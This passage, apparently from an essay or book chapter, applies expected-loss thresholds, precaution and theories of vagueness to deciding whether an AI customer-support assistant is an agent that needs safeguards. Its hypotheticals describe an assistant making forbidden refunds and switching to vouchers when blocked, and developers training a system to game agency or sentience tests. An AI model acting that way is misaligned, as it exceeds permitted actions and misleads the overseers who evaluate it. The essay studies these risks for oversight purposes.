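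The risk of covering too many systems is greater for agency than for sentience, because some evidence of agency is easy to find. A spell-checker reliably steers text towards correct spelling, and a ten-line program can get a perfect score for pursuing a goal. The definition of an agency candidate excludes such programs by requiring that a goal explain the behaviour better than a simple rule does, and that the outcome come at other people's expense. A spell-checker meets neither condition. Thousands of customer-service systems might still qualify, but that is tolerable if each needs only logs and a weekly check of the totals.

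### Signs that a model can copy

Researchers at Imperial College London built robotic patients that show human expressions of pain when pressed, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. A visitor who didn't know this might think the robots were suffering. Birch uses them to introduce the gaming problem, in which a system shows signs that people treat as evidence of sentience without being sentient. Large language models are especially prone to it because their training text is full of descriptions of feelings that other people found believable.

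Birch imagines a model that is asked for an advertisement for a soldering iron and replies that it is miserable and wants to convince the user of its sentience. He thinks this would raise the probability of sentience only slightly, because the most likely explanation is a hidden instruction or a goal that such talk serves, such as keeping the user engaged. A working party he took part in concluded that nobody can assess sentience in a language model from what it writes. He recommends discounting any sign of sentience that the system or its designer may have gamed, and looking inside the system for structures that are important in theories of consciousness.

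Imitation causes less trouble for judgements of agency than for judgements of sentience. A robot that copies a pained expression isn't in pain, but a system that copies every step of steering towards closed tickets, including finding a new route when the old one is blocked, does steer towards them in the thin sense that matters for refunds. Only the system's remarks are easy to imitate, so the evaluator should give no weight to a statement such as "I really want to get this resolved for you".

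The greater worry about agency is that signs of it may be missing. A company that wants to stay below the threshold could train its assistant to call itself a tool without changing any of its refund decisions. A developer that knew the evaluator's test complaints could also train the assistant to handle those particular complaints well. The evaluator should therefore keep the complaints private and write new ones for each version of the model.

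## Rules that weigh expected harm

Under Birch's tests, people decide how much risk to accept. When the loss from each possible mistake can be measured in dollars, an evaluator can instead multiply each loss by its probability and compare the results. Medical researchers developed such a rule in the 1970s for doctors who must choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Computer scientists apply the same calculation to programs that block suspicious card payments.

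### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the support assistant is an agent, in the narrow sense that it steers towards closed tickets. C_over is the loss from treating a tool as an agent, and C_under is the loss from treating an agent as a tool. Treating the assistant as an agent is a mistake only if it is a tool, so the expected loss is (1 − p) · C_over. Treating it as a tool has an expected loss of p · C_under. The evaluator should therefore treat it as an agent when

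(1 − p) · C_over < p · C_under

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

Only the ratio of the two losses matters, so doubling both doesn't change the decision. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that it can be best to act as if one description were true even when the other is more probable. For example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the medical version of the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is how much a treatment helps a patient who has the disease and H is how much it harms one who doesn't. With C_under in place of B and C_over in place of H, the two formulas are the same.

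In the earlier estimates, needless safeguards cost the retailer $20,000 and missing ones cost $480,000, so the retailer should add safeguards if the probability that the system is an agent exceeds 20/(20 + 480), or 4%. Wrongly shifting responsibility to a tool cost $300,000 and wrongly withholding it from an agent cost $30,000, so the threshold for shifting responsibility is 300/(300 + 30), or about 91%. An evaluator who puts the probability of agency at 10% should add the safeguards, as for an agent, and keep the retailer responsible, as for a tool. At that probability, the expected loss is 0.1 × $480,000 = $48,000 without safeguards and 0.9 × $20,000 = $18,000 with them.

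The evaluator's three colleagues gave estimates of the probability ranging from 2% to 20%. Their disagreement doesn't affect the decision about responsibility, because the whole range is far below the 91% threshold, but it does affect the decision about safeguards, because the range includes the 4% threshold. The colleague at 2% would leave the safeguards out and expect to save $10,000, while the colleague at 20% would add them and expect to save $80,000. If they had to choose immediately, adding the safeguards would be the better compromise, since adding them by mistake would cost much less than leaving them out by mistake.

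### Measuring every cost from one baseline

Elkan warns that people often build cost tables that make no economic sense, and gives the example of a well-known German credit dataset. Its table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid a loan, and no cost to refusing one who would have defaulted. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same amount of money in both cases, so the table mixes a missed profit with an actual loss.

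The retailer's figures have the same flaw. It pays $20,000 for logs, monitoring and review whether the assistant is an agent or a tool, but the calculation includes that cost only if the assistant is a tool. Including it in both cases raises the expected loss with safeguards from $18,000 to $20,000 and the threshold to 20/480, or 4.2%. The difference is too small to change any decision about the assistant, so the simpler calculation is adequate here. If the safeguards cost $200,000, the same mistake would put the threshold at 29% when it should be 42%.

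Safeguards can also fail. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (Felder and Mayrhofer, 2017) adds the possibility of failed treatment to the medical model. If the retailer's safeguards prevented only half the loss from an agent, C_under would fall to $240,000 and the threshold would rise to 20/260, or 7.7%.

### Whether another test is worth buying

The colleagues could gather more evidence instead of arguing about the range. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derive two thresholds for the probability of disease that tell a doctor whether to test a patient. A test is worth its cost and risk only when the probability lies between them. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, and should treat without testing above the upper one.

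Suppose it costs $5,000 to test the assistant on the complaints in which a tracking link is sometimes faster than a refund. The test detects 80% of agents and wrongly flags 10% of tools, and the retailer adds safeguards only if the test flags the assistant. If the probability that the assistant is an agent is 10%, there is a 2% chance that it is an agent the test misses, which adds 0.02 × $480,000 = $9,600 to the expected loss. There is a 9% chance that it is a wrongly flagged tool, which adds 0.09 × $20,000 = $1,800. The test therefore cuts the expected loss from $18,000 to $11,400, a saving of $6,600, so it is worth running at $5,000 but not at $7,000.

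The next table gives expected losses for all three colleagues in thousands of dollars. The last column includes the price of the test.

| Probability of an agent | No safeguards | Safeguards | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.6 | 19.6 | 8.9 |
| 10% | 48.0 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| 20% | 96.0 | 16.0 | 25.8 |

The first two colleagues disagree about safeguards but would both buy the test. The third wouldn't, because even a clean result would leave that colleague's estimate at 5.3%, above the 4% threshold, so the test couldn't change the decision. On these figures, Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds are 1.8% and 11.4%, and the test is worth buying only for estimates between them.

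This treats the test result as a yes or no. Mungan argues in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that many medical tests give a graded result, and that ignoring the grades makes testing look less useful than it is. The tracking-link test also gives a graded result: it measures how often the assistant picks the faster option, and the evaluator chooses what frequency counts as suspicious. A looser standard might detect 95% of agents and wrongly flag 30% of tools. For the colleague at 20%, the expected loss including the test would then be $14,600, less than the $16,000 for adding safeguards straight away. All three colleagues would now pay for the test, although the one at 2% should keep to the stricter standard.

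### Whether the label can drop out

The retailer cares about how much money it will lose, and the probability that the assistant is an agent is only a means of estimating that loss. An evaluator could instead estimate the loss directly from the assistant's capabilities, propensities and access. If an evaluator who already knows all three would not change the estimate after learning that the assistant is an agent, the label "agent" is redundant.

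Djulbegovic and colleagues describe a medical problem that supports leaving the probability of the disease out of the calculation. Patients who have had a blood clot may take anticoagulants to prevent another. Doctors diagnose a recurrence by finding a new clot, the event the drug is meant to prevent. Multiplying the probability of the disease by the harm of a clot would therefore count the clot twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead take the patient's condition as given and ask how likely the event must be for treatment to be worthwhile. Their threshold is the harm of the treatment divided by the share of events it prevents.

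An evaluator who defined an agent as "a system that makes forbidden refunds" would double-count in the same way. The evaluator could instead calculate how large the loss must be to justify the safeguards. If the safeguards cost $20,000 a year and prevent 80% of the loss from forbidden refunds, they pay for themselves once that loss exceeds 20,000/0.8 = $25,000 a year. At $30 each, this is about 69 forbidden refunds a month, or 1.7% of 4,000 monthly complaints. The evaluator can test for that rate without mentioning agency. If the true rate were 1.7%, the chance of seeing no forbidden refunds in 300 ordinary complaints would be less than 1%.

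For the assistant's present permissions, this is probably the better method. Its weakness is that a rate measured under test conditions may not hold under others. Two assistants with the same access might each make forbidden refunds in 1% of complaints, but once the retailer blocks those refunds, only the one that steers towards closed tickets is likely to start issuing vouchers instead. Their records are the same, so the evaluator needs the hypothesis about their goals to predict this difference, on which the $480,000 estimate depends.

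A complete list of a system's propensities, including "finds another route when blocked", would make the label "agent" unnecessary for predicting its behaviour. Nobody has such a list, and a hypothesis about the system's goal summarises many entries that no one has tested. The hypothesis also matters when good behaviour in a test might itself serve the goal. "Steers towards closed tickets" is much more useful here than "agent" alone, because it implies which changes are likely to cause trouble. Apart from prediction, the label may still be necessary if a law attaches duties to agents or if agency affects whether a system's own interests count.

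### Why not split the difference?

Evaluators may be tempted to respond to a 10% probability with a tenth of the safeguards. Eric Schwitzgebel has examined the same temptation in a case with much higher stakes.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for AI Systems of Debatable Moral Personhood* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) considers AI systems that might deserve the same moral consideration as human beings but might also deserve far less. Schwitzgebel calls a system's personhood "debatable" when there is substantial doubt about the facts, not when the system is a borderline case. He uses "personhood" to mean moral standing, which is a separate matter from agency. He thinks even a talking robot that patrols a shopping mall and begs for mercy would not yet qualify, so the support assistant doesn't either.

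Suppose people think there is a 15% chance that such a system is a person. If it costs $10 a month to run, deleting it to pay for a Disney subscription is morally similar to accepting a one-in-six risk of someone's death in exchange for the subscription. Treating the system as a full equal is also dangerous. In a fire, a rescuer would have to save six robots rather than five people, even though the robots are probably not conscious. Developers could no longer freely switch off or modify a dangerous system. Even a safety test in a simulated world might count as deception and imprisonment, in which case the evaluator would have to justify testing the system in a copy of the shop.

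In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel compares five ways to treat such systems. The options involve rights, which protect the system, and safeguards, which protect other people from it, but each option has a counterpart in the retailer's decision.

| Option | For a debatable person | Counterpart for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No rights | Its owner may delete it at will | No safeguards |
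| Full rights | A vote and an equal claim to rescue | Every available safeguard |
| Animal-like rights | No abuse, and deletion only for a good reason | Safeguards that staff may skip when busy |
| Credence-weighted rights | 15% of a vote and an 85% income tax | A tenth of each safeguard |
| Patchy rights | Full protection from assault, no right to reproduce | Complete logs, no approval for small refunds |

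Animal-like rights for an AI system require only minimal sacrifices from people, because human interests take priority whenever protecting the system would require more. For the same reason, these rights would still permit something equivalent to slavery if the system were a person.

Credence-weighted rights can fail whether or not the system is a person, although they look like the fairest compromise. Suppose a system has a 15% chance of being a person. If it is one, it gets only 15% of what it deserves. If it isn't, a rescuer would still save seven such systems over one human being, because their combined weight is 1.05. The treatment is wrong in both cases because each system in this example is either fully a person or not one at all. Some rights also stop working when scaled down. A thief who takes $1,000 from the system and has to repay only 15% of it still profits by $850.

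A supporter of expected value could reply to Schwitzgebel that every choice under uncertainty risks being wrong, and that the average result is what matters. That reply is fair, but it doesn't support splitting the difference, because weighing two possibilities by their probabilities doesn't require acting partly on each. Suppose half the safeguards cost the retailer $10,000 and prevent half the loss. At a probability of 10%, the expected loss is 0.9 × $10,000 + 0.1 × $240,000 = $33,000. This is halfway between $48,000 without safeguards and $18,000 with all of them, so the half measure is worse than the full one. Half measures do even worse when a safeguard works only as a whole. For example, a log that records every other payment costs nearly as much as a complete one, but can't be used to check whether the refunds on an order added up to more than $50.

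Safeguards are worth scaling when a partial version prevents most of the harm. In the earlier figures, a reviewer who checked only the flagged tenth of payments caught 27 of 40 wrong ones. The frequency of checks also scales well, since counting the totals twice a week instead of once roughly halves what the retailer can lose before anyone notices. Whether a payment needs approval can depend on the individual payment. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) describes an agent that can act, abort or escalate to a human supervisor, and treats escalation as a fixed cost that removes the risk of a catastrophe. If three minutes of a reviewer's time costs $2 and the review always works, a $50 refund is worth escalating when it has more than a 4% chance of being wrong, and a $10 refund when it has more than a 20% chance.

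Other choices are all-or-nothing, such as whether the assistant has the address-change tool and whether staff can shut it down. For these, patchy treatment, with full caution in some areas and none in others, is more practical. The retailer's best policy so far, which combines safeguards with full responsibility for the retailer, is patchy.

Schwitzgebel suspects that patchy rights are the best option if debatable persons exist, because governments could mostly use familiar laws and withhold the rights that endanger people most. He would still rather avoid the problem, and he and Mara Garza recommend building only systems that are clearly persons or clearly not, though he admits that this could block very valuable technology. The retailer could likewise go back to a program that only drafts replies, but it would lose most of the benefits it bought the assistant for.

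### Invented probabilities

All these calculations need a probability that the system is an agent, and nobody knows how to check that probability. The machine-learning library scikit-learn includes an example that applies Elkan's threshold to credit decisions. According to its documentation, the threshold is safe in theory if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. A model is calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. A bank can check this against thousands of past loans, but the evaluator has no collection of assistants known to be agents or tools to check against.

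A probability that is accurate for one group of systems can mislead when applied to another. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when the base rate changes. For example, a detector calibrated on a collection in which half the systems were agents might give the assistant an 80% probability of being an agent. If only 5% of customer-service systems are agents, the corrected probability is about 17%.

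This objection rules out treating 10% as a measurement, but the threshold is still useful because it shows how accurate the estimate has to be. Anyone sure that the probability is above 4% doesn't need a more precise estimate. The evaluator can also start with a probability and calculate how large the loss must be to justify the safeguards. They are worth adding only if an unguarded agent would cost more than $980,000 at a probability of 2%, or more than $80,000 at 20%.

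Working backwards can show that a different number matters more, such as how long the forbidden refunds go unnoticed. If an accountant noticed them after two months instead of a year, and the cost of making amends fell in proportion, C_under would fall to $80,000 and the threshold would rise to 20%. None of the three colleagues would then have a clear reason to pay for the safeguards. It is much easier for the retailer to find out how quickly its accountant notices such refunds than whether its assistant has a goal.

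A ranking may also be reliable when the percentages aren't. Elkan describes a simple kind of classifier that treats related pieces of evidence as independent. This usually makes its probabilities too extreme, but it tends to rank cases in the right order. He recommends choosing its cut-off by experiment. An evaluator who has assessed fifty assistants could choose a cut-off in a similar way, by checking how far down the ranking the ones that later caused losses appeared.

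### Tiny chances of vast harm

Suppose someone suggests that the support assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster. The expected loss is $1 million, more than three times the $320,000 annual cost of shutting the assistant down. Under a rule that weighs expected harm, the retailer would have to shut it down because of a claim that nobody has any evidence for.

Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* illustrates how large numbers can overwhelm low probabilities. In its example, one project improves the lives of 100 million farmed shrimp by 0.01 units of value each, and another improves the lives of 1,000 people by 40 units each. If shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient, the expected gain is 100,000 units for the shrimp and 40,000 for the people, so maximizing expected value favors the shrimp.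 Some people find this conclusion abhorrent.

One response is to ignore negligible chances, an option that Sebo's *Moral Circle Explosion* mentions without settling on it. But small risks can add up across copies of the same software. If 10,000 retailers each run a copy of the assistant that carries an independent one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1%. The developer shouldn't ignore that combined risk, even if each retailer may ignore its own.

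For the support assistant, a better response is to ask how the disaster would happen. If it can refund at most $50 on each of 4,000 complaints a month, its refunds can't exceed $200,000 a month. Anyone who predicts a larger loss has to name another route, such as a fault in the payment limit, which the evaluator can then test. This doesn't help with a system that has broad access to other organisations' computers, because there may be a plausible route to a vast loss.

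Clatterbuck herself responds by considering decision rules that allow for risk aversion, and she distinguishes three kinds of aversion. One is aversion to the worst outcomes, which means giving them extra weight. A formal version by Lara Buchak starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds the possible gain over it multiplied by the square of that gain's probability. A coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100 is worth $50 on average, but −$25 under this rule (−$100 + 0.25 × $300). For the assistant, the rule lowers the threshold for safeguards from 4% to about 2.1%.

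The other two kinds of risk aversion have different effects. Someone averse to wasted effort will dislike paying for safeguards that have a 90% chance of being needless, which raises the threshold. Someone averse to acting on uncertain probabilities will want better evidence first, and may buy the test even at $7,000. An instruction to "be careful" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of risk aversion. Żuradzki similarly criticizes Birch in a 2026 commentary, asking him to distinguish more clearly between forms of risk aversion that lead to different policies.

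Comparing averages can also miss the risk of a rare catastrophe. *Admissibility Alignment* warns that policies with similar expected results may differ greatly in their worst cases. A guaranteed loss of $20,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20 million have the same expected loss, but only the second could bankrupt the retailer. If a system could do that much damage, the evaluator should compare averages and also set a limit on the worst case.

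### When the losses fall on different people

Adding up losses counts a dollar the same no matter who loses it. Clatterbuck notes that some moral theories reject this. On Martha Nussbaum's view, justice requires every individual to reach a certain level of various capacities, and a benefit to one can't make up for a loss to another.

The retailer's threshold for shifting responsibility to the assistant depends heavily on whose losses it counts. Only $100,000 of the $300,000 lost by wrongly treating the assistant as responsible falls on the retailer. If the retailer counted only its own losses, the threshold would fall from 91% to 100/(100 + 30), or 77%. If it also expected few customers to complain, the threshold could fall much further, and the calculation would favour the retailer.

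The evaluator should list each group's losses separately before adding them together. If a policy saves money overall but leaves some customers worse off, the retailer can use part of the saving to compensate them. It has to actually pay them, because a theoretical surplus doesn't help someone whose $900 laptop went to the wrong address. For harms that money can't repair, such as a stranger reading private records, a fixed limit on access makes more sense than putting a price on the harm.

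### Where this rule and precaution disagree

Of the three principles that Sebo compares for beings that might be sentient, the expected-value principle is closest to the threshold formula. At a probability of 10%, the formula and Birch's tests both lead to adding the light safeguards. They lead to different choices when the probability is low but the stakes are high, or the reverse.

At 2%, the expected loss without safeguards is only half the loss with them, so the formula favours leaving them out. A group using Birch's tests might still treat the assistant as an agency candidate and require safeguards, because the possible loss of $480,000 exceeds the $10,000 it is willing to risk. If a refund limit of $5,000 made the loss from an unguarded agent a hundred times larger, the threshold would drop to about 0.04%, and even the colleague who started at 1% should want safeguards before running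 any test. A precautionary rule that requires a 40% probability would not prompt any discussion of safeguards at these probabilities.

Precautionary rules usually set how much evidence they require without considering the size of the possible loss. For instance, the framework that Birch's group used for crabs and octopuses relies on four neurobiological and four behavioural criteria, as Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) explain in *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*. A fixed standard of evidence guards against exaggerated claims of disaster, but it can delay action when there is a small but real chance of a large loss.

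The approaches also differ over which mistake to avoid. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, observe that caution alone doesn't determine which one. A scientist wary of publishing falsehoods waits for strong evidence, while one wary of missing a poison publishes on weak evidence. Birch argues that denying sentience to a sentient being tends to do more harm than the opposite mistake. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this depends on how often each mistake happens and how bad it is, which is much of what people disagree about. They add that someone could just as well be cautious about restricting liberty, and demand good evidence of harm before imposing any precaution.

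The threshold formula works better here because the evaluator has to state both losses and can reach opposite answers for safeguards and responsibility. Precaution takes less work, and it is better when nobody can put a sensible number on one of the losses, as with the assistant's own possible interests. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, recommends precaution for giving animals basic protections, and a similar division would suit the retailer. Complete logs and a working off-switch are cheap enough to require for any agency candidate, but the extra $28,000 a year for having staff approve every refund needs a calculation. If the probability that the assistant is an agent is 10%, staff approval would have to prevent another $280,000 of losses from an agent to justify the expense, and the losses that a weekly check of the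 totals would miss are far smaller than that.

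## Deciding when no fact would settle the matter

Suppose testing has shown the evaluator exactly how the support assistant behaves. Without safeguards, it would lose the retailer $480,000 a year. Safeguards would cost $20,000 and prevent the whole loss. The retailer's insurance policy covers losses caused by software tools. It excludes losses caused by an AI agent without safeguards, but it reimburses the cost of safeguards on agents. The retailer wants to claim only what the insurer owes it, so it needs to know whether the assistant is an agent, but the policy doesn't define "agent" and the assistant is a borderline case.

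The example needs an insurance policy because, once the evaluator knows all the facts, the word "agent" matters only if a contract, a law or a moral duty depends on it. If a court were going to interpret the policy, the retailer would face ordinary uncertainty and could estimate how the judge would rule. It is harder to say what an honest retailer should do when there is no right answer.

### Why another test would not help

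In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), the philosopher J. Robert G. Williams compares two cases in which someone at a drunken party may have promised to vote for Mary in an election. In the first, the person has forgotten what they said, so a witness could settle the matter. In the second, they remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and the person was neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough. Looking for a witness then seems pointless, because the person already knows everything a witness could tell them.

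The assistant's case is like the second version. The tracking-link test can show whether the assistant pays refunds in order to close tickets, but not whether a system that chooses its own tools yet waits for customers is enough of an agent to be called one.

Assigning a probability works badly when no fact would settle the question. *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2011) gives the example of a bag containing a coloured patch, which is equally likely to be clearly red or a shade on the border between red and orange. The patch is certain to be red if the border shade counts as red, and has a 50% chance of being red if it doesn't. Someone who thought the border shade was equally likely to count as red or not would put the chance at 75%, which is wrong whether or not the shade counts as red.

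### What theories of vagueness imply

Timothy Williamson thinks there is a fact about whether such a system is an agent. On his view, called epistemicism, a sharp line separates agents from everything else, but nobody can know where it is. The line's position depends on how a whole community uses the word "agent", and slightly different usage would have moved it, so a correct guess would be right only by luck. If Williamson is right, the retailer is uncertain in the ordinary sense and can weigh the two possible losses by their probabilities. But it would still need a probability for each possible position of the line, and no test would supply one.

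Williams objects that this explanation doesn't suit basic moral words. Two communities might both use "permissible" to guide action and assign blame, although one applies it to whatever has the best consequences and the other follows Kant. They would seem to disagree about what is permissible, which means the word has the same meaning in both communities despite the different usage. This objection is weaker for "agent", because if one community called the support assistant an agent and another didn't, they might well be using the word in two senses.

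Other theories give up the assumption that every statement is either true or false and never both. Williams illustrates them with a bower bird that values blue objects. The bird can peck right to gain one blue object or left to gain two borderline blue ones. Each object counts only to the extent that it is true that it is blue.

| Theory | Status of "this object is blue" | Value of pecking left | Better choice |
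|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Neither true nor false | 0 | Right |
| Gluts | Both true and false | 2 | Left |
| Degrees | For example, true to degree 0.6 | 1.2 | Left |

Unlike the bird, the retailer doesn't know what to do on either theory. On the gap theory, the assistant is neither a tool that the policy covers nor an agent that it excludes, and on the glut theory it is both.

Gap and glut theories also have a problem when only one of the options is borderline. Someone has promised the bird something blue and can bring either a clearly blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. The spoon is obviously the better choice, but the most workable versions of both theories permit either. Under a degree theory, the right choice is the option that is permissible to the highest degree, which is the spoon. Williams considers degree theory the most promising of the theories that depart from classical logic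 or its two truth values.

### Following any one cut-off

*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams 2014) develops a theory that keeps classical logic. Its main example, borrowed from Peter van Inwagen, is a machine called the Cabinet, which changes Alpha so much that it is indeterminate whether Omega, the person who comes out, is still Alpha. Before Alpha enters, a broker offers him an investment. If he gives up $100 he would have spent on a last party, Omega will receive thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, so investing is worth +100 to him if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't, while refusing is worth +10 and −90 respectively.

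If the machine instead gave Alpha a 50% chance of surviving, he could compare averages, which are 0 for investing and −40 for refusing. When his survival is indeterminate, Williams sees no basis for taking an average. Each acceptable way of drawing the line between surviving and not surviving, which Williams calls a sharpening, has its own best choice. Under a rule called Caprice, Alpha may act on any sharpening, so he may invest or refuse. Williams adds a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, with the chance of each option matching the share of sharpenings that favor it.

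In his later paper, Williams defends such choices by arguing that anyone who calls Alpha's choice wrong has to take a side on whether Alpha is Omega, so nobody who stays neutral on that question can blame Alpha. This defence is modest, since a critic who draws the line elsewhere can still object, with exactly as much reason as Alpha had.

### Five cut-offs for the support assistant

Suppose there are five admissible cut-offs for "agent", each stricter than the one before. A system could become an agent when it:

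1. chooses its own tools
2. also keeps notes between sessions
3. also pays out money without approval
4. also starts work without a request
5. also runs a whole department for months

The support assistant meets the first three standards, so it counts as an agent under three cut-offs and as a tool under two. The table gives the retailer's losses in thousands of dollars. Safeguards on an agent cost the retailer nothing because the insurer reimburses the expense.

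| | No safeguards | Safeguards | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-offs 1 to 3 (agent) | 480 | 0 | Safeguards |
| Cut-offs 4 and 5 (tool) | 0 | 20 | No safeguards |
| Weighted by share | 288 | 8 | Safeguards |
| Worst loss | 480 | 20 | Safeguards |

Under Caprice, the retailer may add the safeguards or leave them out. Under Randomize, it should add them with 60% probability. Weighting by share treats the three-fifths of cut-offs as a 60% probability, so the expected loss is 0.6 × $480,000 = $288,000 without safeguards and 0.4 × $20,000 = $8,000 with them.

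Williams's rule permits a choice that could cost the retailer $480,000 even when the alternative costs at most $20,000. On Williams's view, this isn't a gamble, because no later discovery will show that the assistant was an agent all along. That is a good reason to doubt that averages mean the same thing here as they do for ordinary risks, but not a reason to ignore the size of the losses. A retailer that dislikes large losses can follow cut-offs 1 to 3 without breaking Williams's rule.

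Minimising the worst loss also favours safeguards, but this rule does not depend on how many cut-offs are on each side. If safeguards cost $479,000 and the assistant counted as an agent on only one cut-off in a hundred, the retailer would still have to buy them. The philosopher Isaac Levi applies a similar rule only as a second step, to choose among options that are best on some view. Williams suggests that Levi's rule might describe how to avoid recklessness, while Caprice still determines what is permissible.

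A degree theorist would add the safeguards because adding them is permissible to degree 0.6 and leaving them out only to degree 0.4. Weighting the losses can lead to a different choice. If the assistant were an agent under only two of the five cut-offs, the degree theorist would leave the safeguards out, even though the weighted losses would be $192,000 without them and $12,000 with them.

The rules differ most in how they treat compromises. Suppose the retailer could replace the full safeguards with a daily check of the totals, which costs $5,000 and still lets through $4,000 of losses a year. On the first three cut-offs, the insurer reimburses the cost of the check and the retailer bears the $4,000. On the other two, the insurer covers the $4,000 and the retailer pays for the check. The weighted loss is 0.6 × $4,000 + 0.4 × $5,000 = $4,400 and the worst loss is $5,000, both lower than for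 full safeguards. Yet Williams's theory rules out the daily check, because it is only the second-best choice on every cut-off.

Williams accepts that a second-best option can be right under ordinary uncertainty. In an example he discusses in *Classicism and Indeterminacy*, ten miners are in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, blocking the other kills all ten, and doing nothing kills one. Someone who doesn't know where the miners are should do nothing, although this would never be the best choice for someone who knew. But when it is indeterminate whether a patient is alive or dead, his theory permits expensive treatment or no treatment, but not a cheap treatment that works moderately well.

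This ban on compromise is the hardest part of the theory to accept. A manager who chose the daily check would lose at most $5,000, and it is difficult to see what the manager would have done wrong.

### When facts are missing too

Ignorance and indeterminacy often occur together. Suppose the developer has updated the assistant, and the retailer thinks there is a 50% chance that it now starts work without a request. The assistant is still an agent on the first three cut-offs and still not one on the fifth. On the fourth, it has a 50% chance of being an agent, so the expected loss is $240,000 without safeguards and $10,000 with them. Safeguards are now the better choice on four of the five cut-offs.

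The evaluator can find out what the update did by leaving the assistant alone for a day and reading the log. That would settle how the assistant is classified under the fourth cut-off, but not whether the fourth cut-off is the right one. It is therefore sensible to apply probabilities to the missing facts within each cut-off, then compare the results across cut-offs. Williams sketches a similar procedure in a footnote to his 2014 paper, but he says in his later paper that a combined theory is still needed.

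### Whether the cut-offs deserve equal weight

Admissible cut-offs are equally defensible by definition, but this doesn't justify giving each of the five equal weight, because the result would depend on how finely the cut-offs are divided. The fifth could easily be split into three, requiring a system to run a department for a month, a quarter or a year. The share of cut-offs that count the assistant as an agent would then fall from three in five (60%) to three in seven (43%), although nothing about the assistant or the word "agent" had changed.

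Williams weights cut-offs equally only for simplicity. His theory allows a more general measure that gives some groups of cut-offs more weight than others, but he doesn't say how to find it. An evaluator could survey competent speakers and weight each cut-off by how many would draw the line there. Those weights would rest on evidence, but only of how popular each cut-off is, and a popular cut-off may not be the most defensible.

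The weights hardly matter for the assistant, because safeguards have the lower weighted loss as long as the cut-offs that count it as an agent have more than 4% of the weight. If safeguards cost $400,000, however, the decision would depend on how the evaluator counts the cut-offs. With five cut-offs, the weighted losses would be $288,000 without safeguards and $160,000 with them. With seven, they would be about $206,000 and $229,000, so the retailer should leave the safeguards out. An evaluator who gets different answers from two reasonable ways of counting shouldn't base the decision on either.

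### Elga's puzzles about sequences of choices

A rule that permits either answer may permit one answer today and the opposite tomorrow. The philosopher Adam Elga used this problem to argue against imprecise probabilities, such as "somewhere between 10% and 80%". He imagines offering someone two bets in a row on the same event. The first loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5. But the first bet looks bad if the event's probability is 80%, and the second looks bad if it is 10%, so a permissive rule lets the person refuse both. Elga concludes that a rational person's probabilities should be precise.

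Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, argues that people can escape this conclusion by treating imprecise probabilities as a case of vagueness. Sarah Moss replies by comparing a person with imprecise probabilities to someone in a moral dilemma. When they have to act, they identify with one precise probability, although their state of mind didn't require that one. Whether refusing both bets was irrational then depends on whether they changed their mind between the bets. Her reply fits how people behave, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a retailer has sincerely changed its mind about its assistant or is just reacting to the cost of safeguards.

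The retailer can run into the same trouble. In January it follows the second cut-off and pays $20,000 for a year of safeguards. In February it follows the fourth cut-off, decides that the assistant is a tool, and cancels the safeguards for a $10,000 refund. The insurer doesn't reimburse cancelled safeguards. The retailer has lost $10,000 and has no protection, which is worse on every cut-off than never having bought the safeguards.

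Williams prevents this by keeping a list of cut-offs. All five are on it at first, and each choice removes those on which that choice was wrong. Buying the safeguards in January removes cut-offs 4 and 5. The assistant is an agent on the remaining three, so the retailer may not cancel in February.

Elga then found a problem for this version too. Suppose the insurer offers the retailer $1,000 to wait a week before deciding. Waiting costs nothing else, so the retailer should obviously accept. But if it expects to choose at random next week, with a 60% chance of adding safeguards, its expected loss from waiting is as follows:

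- On cut-offs 1 to 3, 0.4 × $480,000 − $1,000 = $191,000, compared with nothing for adding safeguards now.
- On cut-offs 4 and 5, 0.6 × $20,000 − $1,000 = $11,000, compared with nothing for leaving them out now.

Waiting isn't the best choice on any cut-off, so the theory seems to forbid taking free money.

Williams offers several solutions. The retailer could decide now what it will do next week, which makes "wait, then add safeguards" a single option, and the best one on cut-offs 1 to 3. This works in simple cases, but nobody can plan for every possible event. He therefore suggests associating each cut-off with a complete plan and requiring only that each choice fit at least one plan still on the scoreboard. Every plan here begins with waiting, so the retailer should take the $1,000.

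Williams's most ambitious answer, "mind-making", is that when the retailer acts, it forms a real belief that the assistant is an agent, knowing that it could equally well have judged otherwise. If the retailer also assumes that it will act rationally next week, then under each cut-off it can expect to make the right choice after waiting. He finds this attractive but admits that it is far more controversial. For a company, the idea of a plan is enough, since a written policy can commit it without anyone forming a new belief.

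The theory also treats a random choice differently from a coin toss. If the retailer lets a coin decide, its action is second best on every cut-off, and it hasn't taken a position that would bind it in February.

### When no classification is necessary

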